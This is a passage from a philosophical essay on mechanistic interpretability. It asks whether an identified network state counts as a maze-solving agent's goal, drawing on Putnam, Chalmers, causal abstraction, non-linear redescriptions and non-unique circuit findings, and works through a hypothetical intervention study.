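In real networks, a variable seldom has its own set of units. Geiger and colleagues describe a network that learned to judge whether two pairs of objects either both match or both differ. The natural algorithm compares the objects within each pair and then compares the two answers. Researchers couldn't find those intermediate answers in any set of units, but they found them after rotating the layer's activation space, which means describing the same activations along different axes. Similarly, the attraction to cheese was the average of two activations.

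Geiger and colleagues say that a network implements an algorithm if the algorithm is an abstraction of the network under some permitted redescription. The difficulty is deciding which redescriptions to permit.

### Every algorithm in a rock

In 1988 Putnam argued that every ordinary physical system implements every finite automaton (a machine with a fixed list of states). Chalmers (1996) illustrates the argument in *Does a Rock Implement Every Finite-State Automaton?* with a rock between 12:00 and 12:07 and a machine that alternates between two states, A and B.

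1. The rock's surroundings keep affecting it, so it is never in exactly the same total state twice. Call its states during the seven minutes s₁ to s₇.
2. Let a be the state of being in s₁ or s₃ or s₅ or s₇, and let b be the state of being in s₂ or s₄ or s₆.
3. During those seven minutes the rock goes through a, b, a, b, a, b, a. If we match a with A and b with B, it has gone through the machine's states in the right order.

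If this is all that implementation takes, finding an algorithm in a network tells us nothing about the network.

Chalmers objects that the match covers only what happened in those seven minutes. A real implementation would go from A to B however it came to be in A, but in slightly different conditions the rock might have done something else. Most machines also have rules for states that don't come up in a particular run, and nothing in the rock corresponds to those rules. One could also object that a and b are arbitrary lists, as D* was, but Chalmers doesn't rely on this because he doubts that there is an objective distinction between natural and unnatural states that could rule them out.

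Chalmers then shows that this objection isn't enough either. Suppose the rock contains a "clock", a part that reliably goes through a series of states, and a "dial", a part that stays in whatever position someone puts it. For a machine without inputs, we can match combinations of clock and dial states to the machine's states so that the what-ifs hold too. As Geiger and colleagues summarise it, he eventually replied by considering machines whose states have several components. Each component needs a corresponding part of the physical system, and those parts have to affect one another as the components do. A rock presumably has no parts that interact like the mouse's goal and map.

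The requirements of causal abstraction are similar, but they are not enough. In *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma*, Sutter, Minder and colleagues (2025) prove that if we permit any redescription, however complicated, then any algorithm for a task is an abstraction of any network that performs the task. The proof also makes some fairly mild assumptions, such as that no layer loses information about the input and that each layer's activations could lead to any possible output. Geiger and colleagues regard this result as an even stronger version of Putnam's argument.

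Roughly, this is possible because a complicated redescription can itself perform the computation attributed to the network. If a layer retains all the information in the picture, a redescription of that layer can recover the picture, compute the cheese's location and label the result "goal". When the researcher changes that label, the redescription can select activations that happen to make the later layers produce the right step.

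Sutter and colleagues also found such redescriptions in practice. They asked language models to name the recipient in sentences where one of two people gives something to the other. With non-linear redescriptions, a simple algorithm reached an interchange accuracy of 100% even on untrained models with random weights. The algorithm could also be aligned with small models that never learn the task. In the same way, a researcher could get a perfect score for a mouse's "goal" even if the mouse wandered at random.

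### Which redescriptions should count?

Most researchers permit only linear redescriptions, such as rotations. This restriction seems to block the trick. In the largest of these language models, linear redescriptions scored almost perfectly only once training had finished, and their accuracy followed the model's own performance fairly closely. Sutter and colleagues are inclined to see this as support for the linear approach, though they admit they can't give a formal reason.

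A linear rule could also miss a real goal. Geiger and colleagues mention small networks that store sequences in a clearly non-linear form. The language model on the grid may be another case, since a non-linear probe read its map much better than a linear one. If the mouse stored its goal in such a form, a researcher who tried only rotations might conclude that the mouse had no goal.

She could permit more complicated redescriptions and apply the same search to an untrained mouse. If the search finds a "goal" there too, its success on the trained mouse means little. She should also test the redescription on cases unlike the ones she used to find it. Sutter and colleagues found a redescription using one set of names, and its accuracy was low when they tested it on a different set. For the mouse, she could find g using mazes with the cheese in any of three corners, then test it on mazes with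 the cheese in the fourth.

Geiger and colleagues are more permissive about what counts as implementation. They accept any redescription, because even a very complicated one shows how someone could in principle control the network through the algorithm. But they deny that every true claim about implementation is a good explanation. We usually want to know what a system will do in untested cases or after further training, and a redescription that doesn't reflect how the network works won't help much with that.

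This is a reasonable position on implementation, but an identity claim needs a stricter rule. Saying that g is the goal implies something about where in the network the goal is. If the redescription has to calculate the destination from the picture, then the part that picks out the destination is in the researcher's software, and the mouse may have no corresponding part.

### Eighty-five circuits in one small network

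Restricting the redescriptions doesn't guarantee a unique answer. In *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, Méloux, Portet and colleagues (2025) trained a network with two hidden layers of three units to compute XOR, which is 1 when exactly one of two inputs is 1. The network was small enough to search exhaustively, and they matched the steps of candidate algorithms to its units without rotating anything.

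"Everything, Everywhere, All at Once: Is Mechanistic Interpretability Identifiable?" reports 85 circuits in a network trained to compute XOR, where a circuit is a part of the network that still gives the right answers when everything else is removed. On average, there were about 536 consistent ways to interpret the units of a circuit as logic gates, or 45,543 interpretations across all the circuits. The paper also reports a search that started with two algorithms for XOR and looked for places in the network where the steps of each might be computed. This search found 159 mappings that passed every interchange test, including some for each algorithm.

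Fewer than 2% of the networks Méloux and colleagues trained had only one such mapping, and none had only one interpreted circuit. Larger networks had more of both. Choosing the simplest explanation didn't help much, because several were about equally simple. The researchers also doubt that we should dismiss a quite different explanation just because it uses one extra unit.

It's unclear how far this applies to goals in large networks. XOR has only four possible inputs, apart from the noise the researchers added, so there is very little behaviour to test explanations against. The number of explanations fell when networks had to compute several gates at once, at least up to four gates. A goal affects behaviour in many situations, which should rule out more explanations. But Méloux and colleagues still found 3,209 circuits when they examined the last few layers of a larger network that distinguished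 handwritten 0s from 1s.

The researcher can also accept more than one explanation of the whole network, as long as every explanation that passes her tests puts the destination in g. The explanations can differ on how the mouse detects walls. But some of the 159 mappings differed on location, placing the steps of the same algorithm in different parts of the network.

Williams and colleagues would question whether there has to be one right way to divide up a network. A biologist can treat a neuron's firing as a single event or explain it by the opening and closing of ion channels, and both descriptions can be true. They think we should judge a division by how well it helps us understand, predict and intervene on the network, and that different purposes may call for different divisions.

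This is a good answer when the explanations describe the same thing in more or less detail. For example, g could be a vector in one description and a place in another, and still be a single state. It's less helpful when one explanation locates the goal in units 1 to 3 and another locates it in units 4 to 6. An engineer can use whichever explanation gives better predictions for her purpose, but the two sets of units are different states, and the goal can't be identical to both. She'd have to say that "goal" is ambiguous, as Lewis later allowed, or that the goal is a larger state that includes both.

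### A case with two candidates

Suppose the researcher tests the mouse on 1,000 new mazes, each with several objects in it. In 990 of them, g has the value for the place the mouse goes to. When she overwrites g with the value for a different place, the mouse goes there in 960 mazes. She then blocks g by holding it at its average value, and overwrites a second state, h. In 700 mazes, the mouse goes to the place she chose.

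Some of the ten mazes in which g gave the wrong place may not be counterexamples, because the mouse could have been trying to reach the place g indicated and lost its way. But if it walked straight to the ball while g had the value for the cheese, g was not its goal on that occasion.

The researcher could steer the mouse with either g or h in at least 660 mazes (960 + 700 − 1,000 = 660), but we need more investigation to learn what h does when g is working normally. The state h could be a later copy of g, through which g always has its effect, or a spare that the network computes from the picture independently of g and uses only when g is missing.

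If h is a copy of g, overwriting g should change h as well. If h is a spare, overwriting it while g is intact should make no difference. The researcher should also block g and leave h alone, to see whether h takes over on its own. Suppose the mouse reached its original destination in all 1,000 mazes before the block and still reaches it in 700 afterward. Then g's necessity score is 1 − 700/1,000 = 0.3. That seems very low for a state that can redirect the mouse 96% of the time, but a low score is expected if the mouse has a good spare.

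The accounts of identity lead to different conclusions about this mouse.

| Account | What it implies about g |
|---|---|
| Necessary coextension, for all possible systems | Aiming at a place is not the same property as having a value of g. The bird network had already shown this. |
| Necessary coextension, for this network | Also not the same property, if the mouse still aims at places when g is blocked. The matching property would have to mention both g and h. |
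| Contingent identity | If h is an idle spare, g is probably the goal, despite a few exceptions. If h is a copy, "goal" may be ambiguous between them. |
| Identity with the role | The goal is neither g nor h. Both can realise it. |
| Token identity | A particular case of aiming may be a case of g, and another may be a case of h. |
| Interpretationism | The mouse has the goal if wanting something explains its moves well. The values of g are evidence about what it wants. |

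The difference between a copy and a spare matters most for the contingent identity account. Functionalists and interpretationists can accept either result without changing their views of what a goal is, but they would still want to know the answer before attaching an alarm to g.

If h turned out to be a spare, the researcher might limit her claim to this network, with its present weights and with g intact, and say that g is its goal in mazes like the 1,000 she tested. To extend the claim to other networks, she'd have to repeat the work on mice trained from other random seeds. Barez and colleagues treat this as part of what they call stability. They would also vary the settings of the method used to find g, since a state that appears only with one choice of settings may reflect the method more than the mouse.

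### What more data could not settle

Even if g had succeeded in all 1,000 mazes on both tests, with no sign of h, there could still be exceptions. If g failed in 0.3% of such mazes, the researcher would have about a 5% chance of seeing no failures in 1,000. She can reduce that doubt by testing more mazes.

She can't use the same method to rule out the hypothesis that the goal is a second thing, distinct from g, which accompanies g without exception. Call the identity hypothesis I, this rival hypothesis C and her evidence E. By Bayes' theorem,

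P(I | E) / P(C | E) = [P(I) / P(C)] × [P(E | I) / P(E | C)]

The two hypotheses, I and C, predict the same results in every maze and under every intervention, so the last fraction is 1 and testing more mazes does not change the odds between them. She can, however, use white cheese to test the weaker suggestion that g and the goal were correlated only because the cheese was yellow.

To choose between I and C, she needs a reason to find one initially more plausible. Smart's appeal to simplicity gives her a reason to favor I, because C requires an extra state and an extra law correlating that state with g, and neither helps predict anything.

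Identity also makes some questions unnecessary. Once we accept that lightning is an electrical discharge, we don't need to explain why the two always happen in the same place. Likewise, if g is the goal, we don't need to explain why overwriting g changes what the mouse pursues. Someone who prefers C has to add this connection as a further fact.

Simplicity also matters for the ten exceptions. After seeing the original results, someone could define a new state, g*, that fits all 1,000 mazes. It would be the same as g except in those ten mazes, where it would have the value for wherever the mouse went. Geiger and colleagues discuss a similar choice between a simple algorithm that a network follows almost perfectly and a more complicated one that it follows exactly. They suggest that the simple one may explain more, partly because it lets us describe the exceptions as errors. The same seems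 true here. If we patched g* after every exception, the mouse could never fail to reach its goal, and g* would only record where it went. The patches also wouldn't help us predict the next 1,000 mazes, where g* and g make the same predictions.

None of this settles whether g is the goal or only realises it. Lewis and the functionalist believe in the same states and properties, so neither view is simpler, and a second mouse that used h in place of g would be consistent with both views. They can compare how useful each way of speaking is for a given purpose, such as explaining a weakness of one mouse or an ability that both mice share.
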